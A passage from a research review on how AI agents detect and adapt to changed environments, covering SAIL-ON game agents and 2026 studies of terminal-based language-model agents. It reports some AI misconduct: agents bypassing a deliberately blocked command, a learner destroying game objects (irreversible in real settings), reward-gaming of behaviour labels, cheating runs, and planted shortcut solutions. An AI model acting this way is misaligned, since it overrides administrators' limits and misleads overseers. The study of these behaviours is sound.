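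Detection is also difficult because some shifts are harmless. A blurred picture of a dog, for example, still shows a dog. Zhang and colleagues added blurred, stylised and newly collected pictures of the familiar ImageNet classes to the test, to be accepted as familiar. The softmax score's area under the ROC curve, for novel images that resemble the familiar classes, fell from 76.0 to 60.8 per cent. Most detectors lost more than ten points because they flagged many of the added pictures as novel. Zhang and colleagues count this as a fault, since a system that rejects every blurred dog no longer benefits from being able to recognise one.

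But the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2 to 54.4 per cent with the added pictures, so it was getting many of them wrong. Flagging a picture the classifier would get wrong is useful, whether or not the animal is new. The CartPole agent showed the same distinction between a world that looks different and one where the old behaviour fails. A detector that measures only how strange an input is cannot distinguish the two, so a designer who cares about mistakes would do better to test whether alarms predict them.

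### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when novelty is rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95 per cent of novel inputs while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs:

| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 99,900 | 4,995 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, about 2 per cent. For half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The EVA02-L classifier's best detector caught 35 per cent of the images in Fi-ImageNet-1k at a 5 per cent false alarm rate. On images like these, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be correct.

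Feeney and colleagues gave the detectors they tested in Minecraft an easier task by assuming, in their calculations, that a quarter of the frames were novel. When the detectors caught 95 per cent of the novel frames, only 25 to 29 per cent of their alarms were correct, compared with 25 per cent if every frame had been flagged. When the threshold was high enough for 80 per cent of alarms to be correct, no detector caught more than 3 per cent of the novel frames.

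Repeated checks help if the novelty lasts. Suppose the detector whose single alarms are correct 2 per cent of the time examines the same object three times, and its errors are independent. Two alarms in a row would be correct about 27 per cent of the time, and three in a row about 87 per cent. Successive frames from one camera are rarely independent, however, so a second kind of sensor or a view from another angle adds more information than another frame.

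### What foundation models have changed

An ordinary classifier misses the elephant's wings because it learns only what it needs to separate its classes. Foundation models, which are trained on very large and varied datasets, learn much more. Dietterich expects such a model to have features for almost everything people know about. A Onewheel, a self-balancing board with a single wheel, might still be new to the model, but the model should be able to represent it well enough to distinguish it from known objects.

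The evidence up to 2023 was mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions, was much better than an ordinary classifier at detecting images that were very different from the expected ones, but not clearly better when the difference was small. DINOv2, trained on images without labels, improved detection in both cases.

CLIP and similar models can also compare an image with words, which makes a new kind of detector possible. The designer gives the model two lists, one with the names of the familiar classes and one with names of other things. The score is the familiar classes' share of the image's total similarity *a* to all the names:

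`score = Σ_familiar a / (Σ_familiar a + Σ_other a)`

If the second list includes the right fish, a Denison barb gets a low score and the detector flags it. If not, the closest name may well be a familiar fish. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several lists with eight models and counted the novel images missed at a 5 per cent false alarm rate:

| List of other names | Average missed |
|---|---|
| No list (best ordinary score) | 77.8% |
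| Dictionary words unlike the familiar classes | 74.6% |
| About 20 close relatives of each familiar class, from a language model | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the novel images | 13.8% |

The last row shows that the models' features can separate most of these images from the familiar classes, which supports Dietterich's expectation. It is not a usable detector, because a designer would need a list of what was coming. The exceptions to an everyday rule could not be listed in advance either, but here a language model can write nearly 20,000 plausible entries, and even an incomplete list reduces the misses by about a quarter.

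The best list of names for unfamiliar categories depends on the kind of novelty one expects. For images very unlike the training data, *Vision Also You Need* (2026) describes a method in which language models propose names and the detector keeps the one least like the familiar category. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, choosing dictionary words least like the familiar categories hardly helped.

Large training sets also make it harder to say what counts as novel. A model trained on pictures from the web may well have learned from pictures of Denison barbs, so the fish is new only in that it is not on the list of 1,000 classes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) warns against labeling a class as novel in a test when the model has trained on it. The score can then reflect this contamination instead of the quality of the detector.

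### New hazards

Dietterich thinks an open world demands more than detecting new kinds of object. Engineers list the hazards they know and leave a safety margin around each, but they also optimise the design for cost and weight, which can leave it close to a danger nobody listed. He calls the result "robust yet fragile" because small changes in operating conditions can cause a new kind of failure.

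Dietterich gives the example of an automated car that must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way. The car's records show that it kept its distance, so it detects no problem. The images may also all be familiar, in which case a detector of unusual inputs would not respond. To recognise the near miss, the car would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved. He lists this kind of reasoning as a subject that still needs research.

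The repair may be simple once someone knows what was wrong. If a new insect species appears, people can photograph more specimens and retrain the classifier. A new hazard may instead require another sensor, or require the software to represent a new quantity. Dietterich therefore wants designers to keep the whole process of building a system "on standby", so that they can revise their choices when the world changes. In 2024 he wrote that only humans noticed disturbances and compensated for them. Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *AI Autonomy*, argue that agents should start learning from such changes themselves instead of waiting for engineers to retrain them. At the rates in the example above, an agent that did so after every alarm would be responding to a false alarm 98 times in 100.

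## How well did agents cope with changes kept secret from their designers?

Designers who know which change is coming can prepare an agent for it, so a good result is weak evidence that the agent can cope with other changes. In much of the earlier research, the people who built an agent also chose its tests. In SAIL-ON, which DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023, ten teams built agents and six others built tests, with what Holder and colleagues call a firewall between them.

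The test builders mostly altered existing games and tasks. Some tests used Monopoly, Angry Birds, CartPole, a version of Minecraft, and ViZDoom, which is based on the shooting game Doom. In others, agents classified images or recognised activities. By the end of the programme, every agent had to cope with eight types of change in three of these domains and in a separate military one. This made it harder to succeed with tricks that suited a single game.

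Chess can illustrate all eight types:

| Type | What changes | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without goals of their own | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Things that have goals | The opponent uses a new opening |
| Actions | How other agents behave | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
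| Interactions | How things affect one another | Capturing a piece costs the player a piece too |
| Environment | Conditions that don't depend on any one thing | All pieces move forward a square every three turns |
| Goals | What other agents are trying to achieve | Winning requires capturing one piece of each type |
| Events | Changes that no agent directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

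The types describe what changes, not how much harm it does. A chess program can ignore an opponent who thinks for longer, but a new winning condition undermines most of its strategy. In the last phase, agents also had to identify the type of change they had met, using terms that both sides had agreed on, so their designers knew the categories by then but not the particular changes.

### Changes in the world and changes the agent can observe

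Some changes are invisible to an agent, and others exist only in its observations. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, therefore ask three separate questions: whether the world is new, whether the agent's observation of it is new, and whether the agent treats it as new. The world is new if:

`min D(w, w_new) > δ`

*D* measures how much the new state differs from an earlier state *w*. The new state counts as novel if its smallest difference from any state the agent has been through exceeds the threshold δ. The test for observations has the same form but compares only what the agent can observe. The agent treats an input as new if it cannot match the input to any state it knows, or if it assigns the input to a state reserved for novelties.

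The record of earlier states is kept outside the agent, so it includes things the agent has forgotten. Only someone with full access to the world can apply the first test. The answers to the three questions give several kinds of novelty:

| Kind | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | The world and the observation are new, and the agent treats them as new | Pushes on the cart become stronger and the agent reports it |
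| Imperceptible | The world is new but the observation is not | A second pole, which the agent cannot see, changes length |
| Faux | The world is not new, but the observation is, or the agent treats it as new | A transmission error corrupts the picture of a familiar scene |
| Ignored | The world or the observation is new, but the agent does not treat it as new | Pushes on the cart become stronger and the agent carries on |

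The kinds can overlap. For instance, an agent that never reports the hidden pole meets a novelty that is both imperceptible and ignored.

Boult and colleagues measure the harm from a change separately, by regret, which is the extra loss from not taking the best action. They call a change managed if it causes almost no regret. The stronger push in CartPole is usually managed. A constant sideways force on the cart is more serious, because the agent has to push against it. If that force is greater than the agent's own push, the pole will fall whatever the agent does. A low score after a change can therefore mean that no good response existed.

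Evaluators can also score an agent unfairly, for example by marking it down for not reporting the hidden pole, which it had no way to observe. Regret judged from the full state of the world then differs from regret judged from what the agent observed. Boult and colleagues call such cases nuisance novelties and advise evaluators to avoid them or allow for them.

### Scoring a trial

Before a SAIL-ON trial, the agent learned the normal game. The trial began with several normal games, and then the evaluators introduced a change without telling the agent. The change usually stayed in place until the trial ended. The agent kept playing and reported any change it detected. A baseline agent, a strong program with no way of handling novelty, played under the same conditions. The evaluators repeated the trial many times, introducing the change at different points.

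Three measures describe detection. A trial counts as correctly detected if the agent reports a change after it happens and not before. The delay is the number of games between the change and the report, averaged over the correctly detected trials. The false alarm rate is the share of trials in which the agent reports a change too early.

These measures can mislead when read separately. An agent that detects only one change in ten, but detects it immediately, gets a perfect score for delay. A single report before the change also spoils the whole trial, and an agent that wrongly reports a change in 2 per cent of normal games has a 26 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 15 games.

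Two further measures describe how well the agent performs its task:

`reaction performance = agent's score after the change / baseline's score before it`

`task improvement = agent's score after / (agent's score after + baseline's score after)`

Suppose the baseline wins 80 per cent of games before the change and 30 per cent after it, and the agent wins 60 per cent after it. The agent's reaction performance is 60/80, or 0.75. Its task improvement is 60/(60 + 30), or 0.67. A score of 0.5 would mean that it did no better than the baseline. The evaluators also calculated both measures for the first tenth of the games after the change, to see how quickly an agent reacted. They calculated task improvement for the last tenth as well, to see how well the agent eventually performed.

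Neither formula includes the agent's own score before the change. An agent that won 60 per cent of its games throughout, because the change did not affect its method, gets the same results as one whose win rate fell sharply and then recovered to average 60 per cent. Task improvement also depends on how badly the baseline does. If the baseline had fallen to 10 per cent, the same agent would have scored 0.86.

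### Making a pogo stick in Minecraft

Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues describe an agent for Polycraft, a modified Minecraft, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*. The agent must collect materials and make a pogo stick while a rival competes for the same resources. Like PLANEX, it plans with actions that have preconditions and effects, and compares the state it expects with the one it finds.

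The agent's next step depends on what went wrong. If a precondition no longer holds, perhaps because the rival has taken some wood, the agent corrects its picture of the world and makes a new plan. If an action has only some of its expected effects, the agent rewrites its description of that action. If an action has no effect at all, the agent can repeat it, look for a missing precondition such as holding a tool, or try similar actions.

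The team could add two components to this planner. One is a network trained on the normal behaviour of other characters, which flags unlikely actions. The other is a learner that uses trial and error to find a new way to achieve the intended effect when everything else has failed.

The evaluation covered 288 changes, with three tournaments of 50 games for each:

| Version | Correctly detected trials | Trials with a false alarm | Reaction performance | Pogo sticks made after the change |
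|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 83.3% | 3.2% | 73.5% | 64.4% |
| With behaviour network | 86.1% | 6.1% | 72.4% | 64.0% |
| With learner | 84.7% | 2.3% | 74.2% | 66.6% |
| With both | 88.7% | 1.6% | 68.1% | 61.9% |

The version that detected changes best was the worst at making pogo sticks. Goel and colleagues think its two additions interfered with each other. When the learner experiments, it alters the surroundings, and other characters respond. The behaviour network then flags their response as a novelty, and the agent spends more time exploring. But the team evaluated each version only once, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

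The results for particular types of change show more clearly that better detection did not always bring better recovery. The planner alone correctly detected the change in only 61.1 per cent of trials in which other characters took new actions, yet it made the pogo stick in 94.4 per cent of games after such changes. When the environment changed, such as when a wind pushed the player about, it detected the change in 92.2 per cent of trials but made the pogo stick in only 41.1 per cent of games. This is probably because another character's behaviour often has little effect on the agent's plan, while wind can affect every step of it. Adding the behaviour network raised detection of changed goals from 70.0 to 95.6 per cent, but raised the agent's success rate only from 81.2 to 82.7 per cent.

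In one of these changes, the rival started mining diamonds first, which could leave none for the agent. When the agent used only the planner, it never detected this, but it did well because its plan happened to begin with diamonds. With the behaviour network, the agent detected the change and went for the diamonds deliberately.

Luck also helped when the usual way of collecting rubber stopped working. The agent normally attached a tap to a tree and collected rubber from it, but now it had to break the tap to get the rubber. The designers had limited the agent's search for alternatives to actions involving a single object, to keep the search short. Collecting rubber involved both a tap and a tree, so the agent usually gave up. It succeeded on the rare occasions when the rival chopped down the tree. The agent then broke the tap to move it, unexpectedly received rubber, and added this effect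 to its description of the action.

Another change introduced birch trees that gave no rubber. The planner might choose a birch, fail and give up. The learner found that it could break every birch in sight, leaving the planner only oaks to choose from. This works in a game that starts afresh each time, but Goel and colleagues warn that where actions cannot be undone, the learner might destroy every route to the goal.

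The developers knew 216 of the 288 changes while they were building the agent, so the overall scores only partly test how it coped with hidden ones. A separate test of its image detector compared known and hidden changes directly. The team set the detector's threshold using known changes, where the detector caught 66.5 per cent of novel episodes and wrongly flagged 19.4 per cent of normal ones. In the hidden test, it caught 84.9 per cent but wrongly flagged 29.5 per cent. The hidden changes seem to have been easier to detect, but the threshold produced more false alarms than the team had reason to expect.

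### Finding the new rule in Monopoly

*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a Monopoly agent that also predicts the state of the game and compares its prediction with what it observes. When the two differ, it can work out which rule has changed. Suppose a player with 500 dollars pays the fine to get out of jail, which is normally 50 dollars. The agent predicts that the player will have 450 dollars left, but observes 477. It then considers every whole-dollar fine from 1 to 500 and rules out those that contradict the observation. Only 23 fits, so the agent concludes that the fine is now 23 dollars.

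The agent updates a simulator with the new value, then chooses its next move by simulating a few steps after each possible action and estimating how good the resulting position is. The method works only if someone has represented the fine as a quantity that might change, and separate parts of the program look for different kinds of change. The logic program that does this reasoning can also be slow, so the team replaced it with Python code for the external test.

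A third party ran that test with more than 60 hidden changes to actions, interactions and relations, over at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. It labelled each change easy, medium or hard to detect and use. The agent raised no false alarms and missed only a fifth of the hard changes to relations. One change of this type required a player who improved a green property to improve the others in the green group in the same move, or lose the improvement. An agent that never owned the whole group could not discover this rule. Similarly, WorldCloner could not discover that lava had become harmless while it kept to its old route.

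The agent's reaction performance ranged from 113 to 152 per cent. The baseline won 65 per cent of its games, so the agent won between about 74 and 99 per cent. But the agent had already scored between 122 and 150 per cent before the changes, so most of its lead over the baseline came from playing Monopoly well rather than from adapting.

The team's own experiment comes closer to measuring adaptation. It compared the same agent with and without the component that handles novelties:

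| Type of change | Games won with the component | Games won without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 83.2% | 76.4% |
| Interactions | 89.6% | 72.5% |
| Relations | 81.9% | 68.5% |

The component added between 7 and 17 percentage points. Without it, the agent still won more than two-thirds of its games, partly because some of the changes hardly mattered.

### People and programs in Angry Birds

One of the SAIL-ON evaluation teams also compared agents with people. Its testbed, *NovPhy*, uses Angry Birds, in which the player launches birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. The team designed one change of each type and applied it to five kinds of physical task, such as rolling or sliding an object into a pig. In each case, the old solution stopped working, so a player could detect the change just by trying the usual shot.

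The 47 human players had little or no experience of the game and received four changed tasks in each trial, while the agents received 40. In the table, "detected" is the share of trials correctly detected, and "solved" is the share of tasks solved, counting only the second half of those after the change. Datalab, which follows hand-written strategies, was the best detector among the programs. Relational Adapt was one of the two best at adapting. It has no detection score because the evaluators told it when the change began.

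| Change | Detected by people | Detected by Datalab | Solved by people | Solved by Relational Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pig or block has a new colour | 100% | 65% | 95% | 80% |
| A fan blows objects sideways | 95% | 49% | 85% | 67% |
| An upward air current gets stronger | 90% | 44% | 78% | 63% |
| Round wooden objects become magnetic | 95% | 42% | 69% | 72% |
| The slingshot moves to the other side | 100% | 27% | 97% | 0% |
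| Gravity is upside down | 96% | 44% | 92% | 0% |
| The air current pushes down instead of up | 92% | 43% | 78% | 54% |
| A storm starts after the first bird | 97% | 46% | 76% | 20% |

People usually noticed a change on the first task that contained it. Datalab correctly detected the change in about 45 per cent of trials and took about eight tasks to do so. It relied on shifts in its success rate, a weak signal for a program that often fails normal tasks too. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the programs because their trials began with up to 40 normal tasks, compared with at most four for people. This gave the programs many more chances to raise a false alarm.

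Relational Adapt solved slightly more of the magnetic tasks than people did, though only after far more practice. It scored zero when the slingshot moved or gravity was reversed, because it calculated the bird's path with a ready-made planner that assumed normal conditions. The agent could learn which object to aim at but could not correct the planner, so it could not recover however well it learned.

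People had most trouble detecting the stronger air current in tasks that needed only one direct hit. They could not see the change until a bird flew through the current, and then they had to adjust their aim only slightly. In these tasks, people who noticed the change did no better than people who didn't. In some other tasks, including some where the current had reversed, people who took longer to notice the change tended to do worse. Noticing the change sooner may have helped, or better players may simply have noticed it sooner.

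### What the programme's own lessons amount to

Holder and colleagues conclude that recovery did not depend directly on accurate detection, and that an agent must divide its effort between looking for changes and doing its task. The Minecraft results support this, as does the fact that people adjusted to the air current without noticing it. But the Monopoly agent could not have corrected the fine without detecting that the player had 27 dollars more than expected. Detection helps most when a change affects the task and the agent can use the information. It may also matter to the people responsible for a system, even if the system copes by itself.

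The programme's second lesson is that identifying the type of change did little to help agents adapt. The learner that destroyed the birches recovered without an explanation of why they gave no rubber. The labels may have been too general to act on, since a label such as "interactions" doesn't specify how an agent should respond. A precise diagnosis, such as a fine of 23 dollars, is more useful. So the result is stronger evidence against labelling changes by type than against diagnosing them precisely.

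The programme also found that agents that can act have an advantage over those that only classify. A player can try something and observe the result, whereas an image classifier shown a new kind of animal needs someone to give it more information, such as the correct label.

Nobody found a clear way to predict how difficult a change would be. In Monopoly, the evaluators labelled changes easy, medium or hard, but the agent scored lower on the medium changes than on the hard ones. For changes to actions, its reaction performance was 152 per cent on the easy ones, 135 on the medium ones and 143 on the hard ones. For relations, the figures were 146, 122 and 145. Holder and colleagues point out that difficulty depends heavily on the agent's own abilities. This makes it hard to measure progress with hidden tests, because a higher score on a new set of changes might only mean that the new set was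 easier.

### How far the results carry over, and who can check them

Games make adaptation easier because they restart after every failure and give the agent a score. In these tests, the evaluators also introduced only one change per trial, and the change usually lasted long enough for the agent to learn from it. The Monopoly agent could also try out its moves in a simulator, which few real settings would allow.

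The Minecraft agent also received a list of the objects in the room and their locations, so it did not have to recognise them from images. When Goel and colleagues tested a version that could report only the changes its image detector found, it correctly detected changes in 56.6 per cent of trials and raised false alarms in 34.1 per cent. They add that their agent cannot handle entirely new kinds of concept, and that real tasks involve continuous time and space. Comparing predictions with results should be useful outside games, but there is little reason to expect the same success rates.

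Outsiders also have trouble checking hidden tests. Goel and colleagues published a table of changes on which adding the learner helped. The last row lists both the category and the description of the change as "Concealed", so a reader cannot tell whether the agent solved a hard problem or an easy one, or whether a simpler program would have done as well. Holder and colleagues accept that this secrecy makes results difficult for reviewers to verify, but consider it essential for building agents that can handle an open world. Publishing the changes lets others repeat the test, but it also lets the next designers prepare for it, so evaluators then need a new set for every later round.

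## Do language model agents notice when their environment changes?

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can supply new changes to the environment for each round of testing. It was built for language model agents, which act through tools and read the results. The agents in this study control a computer by typing commands into a terminal. Unlike PLANEX or the Monopoly agent, they have no separate component that compares predictions with results, so an agent notices a change only if the model reads the terminal's output and finds something odd in it.

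### Breaking an assumption behind a successful run

The software, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), starts from a task that an agent has already completed and looks for conditions that the successful run relied on but the instructions didn't guarantee. For example, a run might save its output in `/workspace`, which works only if that folder is writable. AGNI makes the folder read-only without changing the instructions or the test for success. The agent has to discover that it can't write there, and can then restore write access and finish the task.

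A change picked at random might make no difference, like turning both dark blue Monopoly properties lime-green, or it might make the task impossible. AGNI has checks to exclude both kinds of change, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does nearly all the work. GPT-5.5 first attempts the original task eight times. If at least one attempt succeeds, it reads the records and lists the assumptions behind the attempts about what the agent will see, which tools it can use, what the system permits, and how the system responds to commands.

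GPT-5.5 then proposes a change that breaks one of the assumptions, builds the altered environment and writes a new reference solution. The new solution must work in this environment and the old one must fail. Next, GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times without knowing what is different, and must succeed at least once. Finally, it reads the attempts and rejects the task if, in any of them, it succeeded without adapting or tried to cheat.

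Singh and colleagues measure success under three conditions: the original task, the changed task, and the changed task with a description of the change added to the instructions. The description doesn't explain how to deal with the change. They calculate:

`adaptation gap = success on original task − success on changed task`

`disclosure gain = success with change disclosed − success on changed task`

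`recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap`

Suppose an agent completes 90 per cent of the original tasks, 60 per cent of the changed ones, and 80 per cent of the changed ones when told what has changed. Its adaptation gap is 30 points, and telling it what has changed recovers 20 of them, or two-thirds. Unlike SAIL-ON's formulas, the adaptation gap accounts for the agent's own score before the change.

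### What seven models lost

The first set has 140 pairs of tasks, drawn from a collection called Endless Terminals. Each model attempted each version five times. The last column gives the fall as a share of the original score:

| Model | Original | Changed | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 34% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 17% |
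| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 63% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 51% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 63% |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 37% |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks, but scores on the original tasks did not reliably predict the size of the drop. GPT-5.4-mini scored five points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but 12 points lower on the changed ones. The average fell from 63.6 to 37.6 per cent on a second set of tasks and from 56.2 to 39.8 per cent on a third, where GPT-5.5 lost only nine points.

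The changes target GPT-5.5's habits, but in all three sets, at least 90 per cent of each model's runs touched the part of the system that had changed.

More reasoning between commands often helped. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate on changed tasks from 41.5 to 61.9 per cent, and GPT-OSS-120B's rate rose from 22.2 to 35.3 per cent. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and scored four points lower at high effort.

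These figures don't show how often an ordinary software update would make an agent fail. AGNI discards changes that leave the old solution working, though many real updates are of this kind. It also discards changes that GPT-5.5 never overcame in eight attempts, which raises GPT-5.5's own score. Each changed task contains one change, and the agent has at most 32 turns to finish. GPT-5.5 also rated how plausibly the changes could occur in practice, and gave 72 per cent of them at least four out of five.

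Telling the agents what had changed recovered 71.7 per cent of the loss on average, and between 59.2 and 82.1 per cent for each model. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in finding out what has changed rather than in adapting to it. But telling an agent that "this folder is now read-only" reveals both that something has changed and what the change is, so the result can't show whether the agents had failed to notice the change or had noticed something was wrong without identifying it.

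### Recognising a change and responding to it

The records of individual runs help to separate them. One task asks for a server that runs in the background. The original runs started it with the `nohup` command, which AGNI replaced with a script that refuses to launch the server. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the error message, identified `nohup` as the obstacle and started the server without it. In another, the same model kept using `nohup` and never got the server working.

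Other changes produce no error message. In one task, the agent counts how many lines in some log files contain each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. AGNI stored the files in a different text encoding, which puts an extra zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search finds nothing. GPT-5.4-mini treated the three zero counts as suspicious, inspected the raw bytes and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In one run, GPT-5.5, usually the stronger model, also treated the zero counts as suspicious, but it repeated the search, got the same result and reported that the words did not occur.

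An agent can also notice a problem but misidentify its cause. GPT-OSS-120B had to create three files from a table of three software releases, but the table had been changed to repeat its header line halfway down. The agent's script treated the repeated header as a fourth release. In one run, the agent noticed that it had four files and attributed the extra one to a blank line. It then tried to delete a file that did not exist and declared the task complete with all four files still there.

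GPT-5.5 labelled every run on the first set of changed tasks according to how far the agent got. "Recognised" means that the agent explicitly treated something as unexpected, "diagnosed" that it identified the changed condition, and "revised" that a new approach removed the obstacle. They correspond closely to detection, diagnosis and adaptation:

| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
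| Recognised | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, but GPT-5.5 completed more than twice as many tasks. Grok-4.20 more often failed to do anything useful after recognising that something was wrong. GLM-5.1 had a similar fault in SaliTrap.

The comparison is not quite even, because GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 ran without reasoning. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without reasoning and lost a smaller share of its successes than any of the other six models.

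Singh and colleagues emphasise that agents often see evidence of a change but fail to diagnose it. This describes Grok-4.20 well, but GPT-5.5 nearly always dealt with a change once it had recognised it. Of all its runs, GPT-5.5 failed in 25.5 per cent and did not recognise the change in 19.4 per cent. If nearly all of its successes came from runs where it did recognise the change, missed changes account for about three-quarters of its failures.

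Weaker models also repeated failed approaches more often. Grok-4.20 did so in 40.7 per cent of runs, compared with 9.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. PLANEX would also have retried a failed approach if a box had jammed. Mistral-Large-3 ended 31 per cent of its runs immediately after a failed or incomplete step.

Correct diagnosis was associated with success in every model. GPT-OSS-120B completed the task 64 per cent of the time when it removed the obstacle after diagnosing it, and 22 per cent of the time when it removed the obstacle without a diagnosis. Part of this difference may be because changes that are easy to diagnose are also easy to handle. Still, a diagnosis this precise is useful, as it was with the Monopoly fine, because an agent that knows `nohup` is blocked can avoid using it.

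GPT-5.5 assigned all these labels, designed the changes, and was one of the models tested. It may interpret its own reasoning more easily than another model's, and so record more diagnoses for itself. The task success figures are more reliable because a fixed program determines whether each task succeeded. The seven models included none from Anthropic or Google, and no newer systems such as GPT-6 Astra.

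AGNI counts an agent as having adapted if it finds a way around the blocked server command, which returned "Operation not permitted". But an administrator might have blocked the command deliberately, and then it would be better for the agent to stop and ask. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete a task by violating a constraint, which matters much more when agents under test can reach real systems.

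### Training on changed tasks

If agents adapt badly because the environments in their training never surprise them, then training on changed environments should help. Singh and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small model, using a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model attempts each task several times, and the training favours the attempts that did better than the others. They kept the amount of training data the same and varied how much of it AGNI had changed:

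| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Half ordinary, half changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| The same tasks in ordinary and changed versions | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| As above, with a label for each command | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Training only on ordinary tasks mostly improved the model's success on ordinary tasks. Adding changed tasks to the training more than doubled its success on new changed tasks and barely reduced its success on ordinary ones. In the last row, the model also had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying.

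The team then tried rewarding the labels themselves. One version gave credit for trying new fixes after a failure, provided the model had first labelled a command as diagnosing or revising. The model learned to use these labels promptly after 88.2 per cent of failures, up from 31.5, but its success on changed tasks fell to 25.1 per cent, and more than 40 per cent of its commands now failed. The reward depended on the form of the model's behaviour, not on whether its diagnoses were correct.

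The paper's result for ECHO, a training method that also makes the model predict what the terminal will print, deserves more attention than it gets there. After training on ordinary tasks alone, ECHO reached 26.3 per cent on changed tasks, nearly as good as GRPO trained with changed tasks. It also did better on the original tasks, at 68.7 per cent. Singh and colleagues point out that ECHO's adaptation gap remained large, but this is partly because its score on the original tasks rose so much. A model that has learned to expect a particular output may be better able to notice when it gets a different one.

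It isn't clear how far the benefit of training on changed tasks extends. The test tasks were new to the model, but AGNI produced the changes in both training and testing, so the model may have learned the kinds of change that GPT-5.5 tends to generate. On the second set of tasks, from another collection, success on changed tasks rose only from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent.

### Finding the answer and not using it

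AGNI's changes usually get in the agent's way, which gives it a reason to look into them. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested how agents respond to a helpful surprise when nothing has gone wrong. They placed a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment. In two of the three benchmarks, the solution was a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. In the third, AppWorld, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

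They counted how often the solution appeared in the agent's view and how often the agent then opened, ran or requested it. The ranges cover three models, GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the team had trained further:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Found the solution | Used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Varied work in a terminal | 79–81% | 37–50% |
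| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Errands in simulated phone and email apps | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

Both columns are shares of all runs. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B used the solution in about 46 per cent of the runs in which it found it, while the other two models used it in about 63 per cent. The claim that agents ignore most of the solutions they find is therefore true only of GPT-OSS-120B on Terminal-Bench, but it is true of all three models on the other two benchmarks.

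The Terminal-Bench figures are also the most favourable, because the instructions told agents to investigate every file they found. Without any advice to explore, GPT-OSS-120B used the solution in 23 per cent of runs, down from 37 per cent. Renaming the file made little difference. On SWE-Bench, agents showed interest in the file in only 7 per cent of runs, even when it was called `SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md`.

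Agents seem to leave such a file unused through inattention more than because using it looks like cheating. Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read the agents' written reasoning after they passed over a solution. It found no case where an agent suspected a trap. Agents said they preferred to do the work themselves in at most 5 per cent of cases in any group. On SWE-Bench, agents did not mention the file in their reasoning in more than 96 per cent of these cases. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the file about half the time, usually without planning to do anything about it. This evidence is limited because written reasoning may leave out some of what influences a model.

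The agents could follow a solution when someone drew their attention to it. Asking GPT-OSS-120B to reflect on what it had just seen raised its use of the solution from 37 to 53 per cent, and telling it to run the file raised use to 95 per cent. Models had responded similarly to hints about the car wash.

When agents could use a dedicated text editor as well as typed commands, they completed more tasks but less often used the solutions they found. Engländer and colleagues suggest that the agents fall back on habits learned with that tool and don't examine their surroundings. The researchers attribute the wider problem to training on examples in which the environment never contradicts the expert's plan. Their attempts to fix it through training failed, including one that removed and restored files partway through a run. AGNI got better results on changed tasks by rewarding completed work, but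 those changes were obstacles, so the results don't show that the same training would make an agent use an unexpected opportunity.

An agent that checks its surroundings only after a failure will overlook any change that leaves its current plan workable, just as WorldCloner kept to its old route after the lava became harmless.

### Changed tools and old dates

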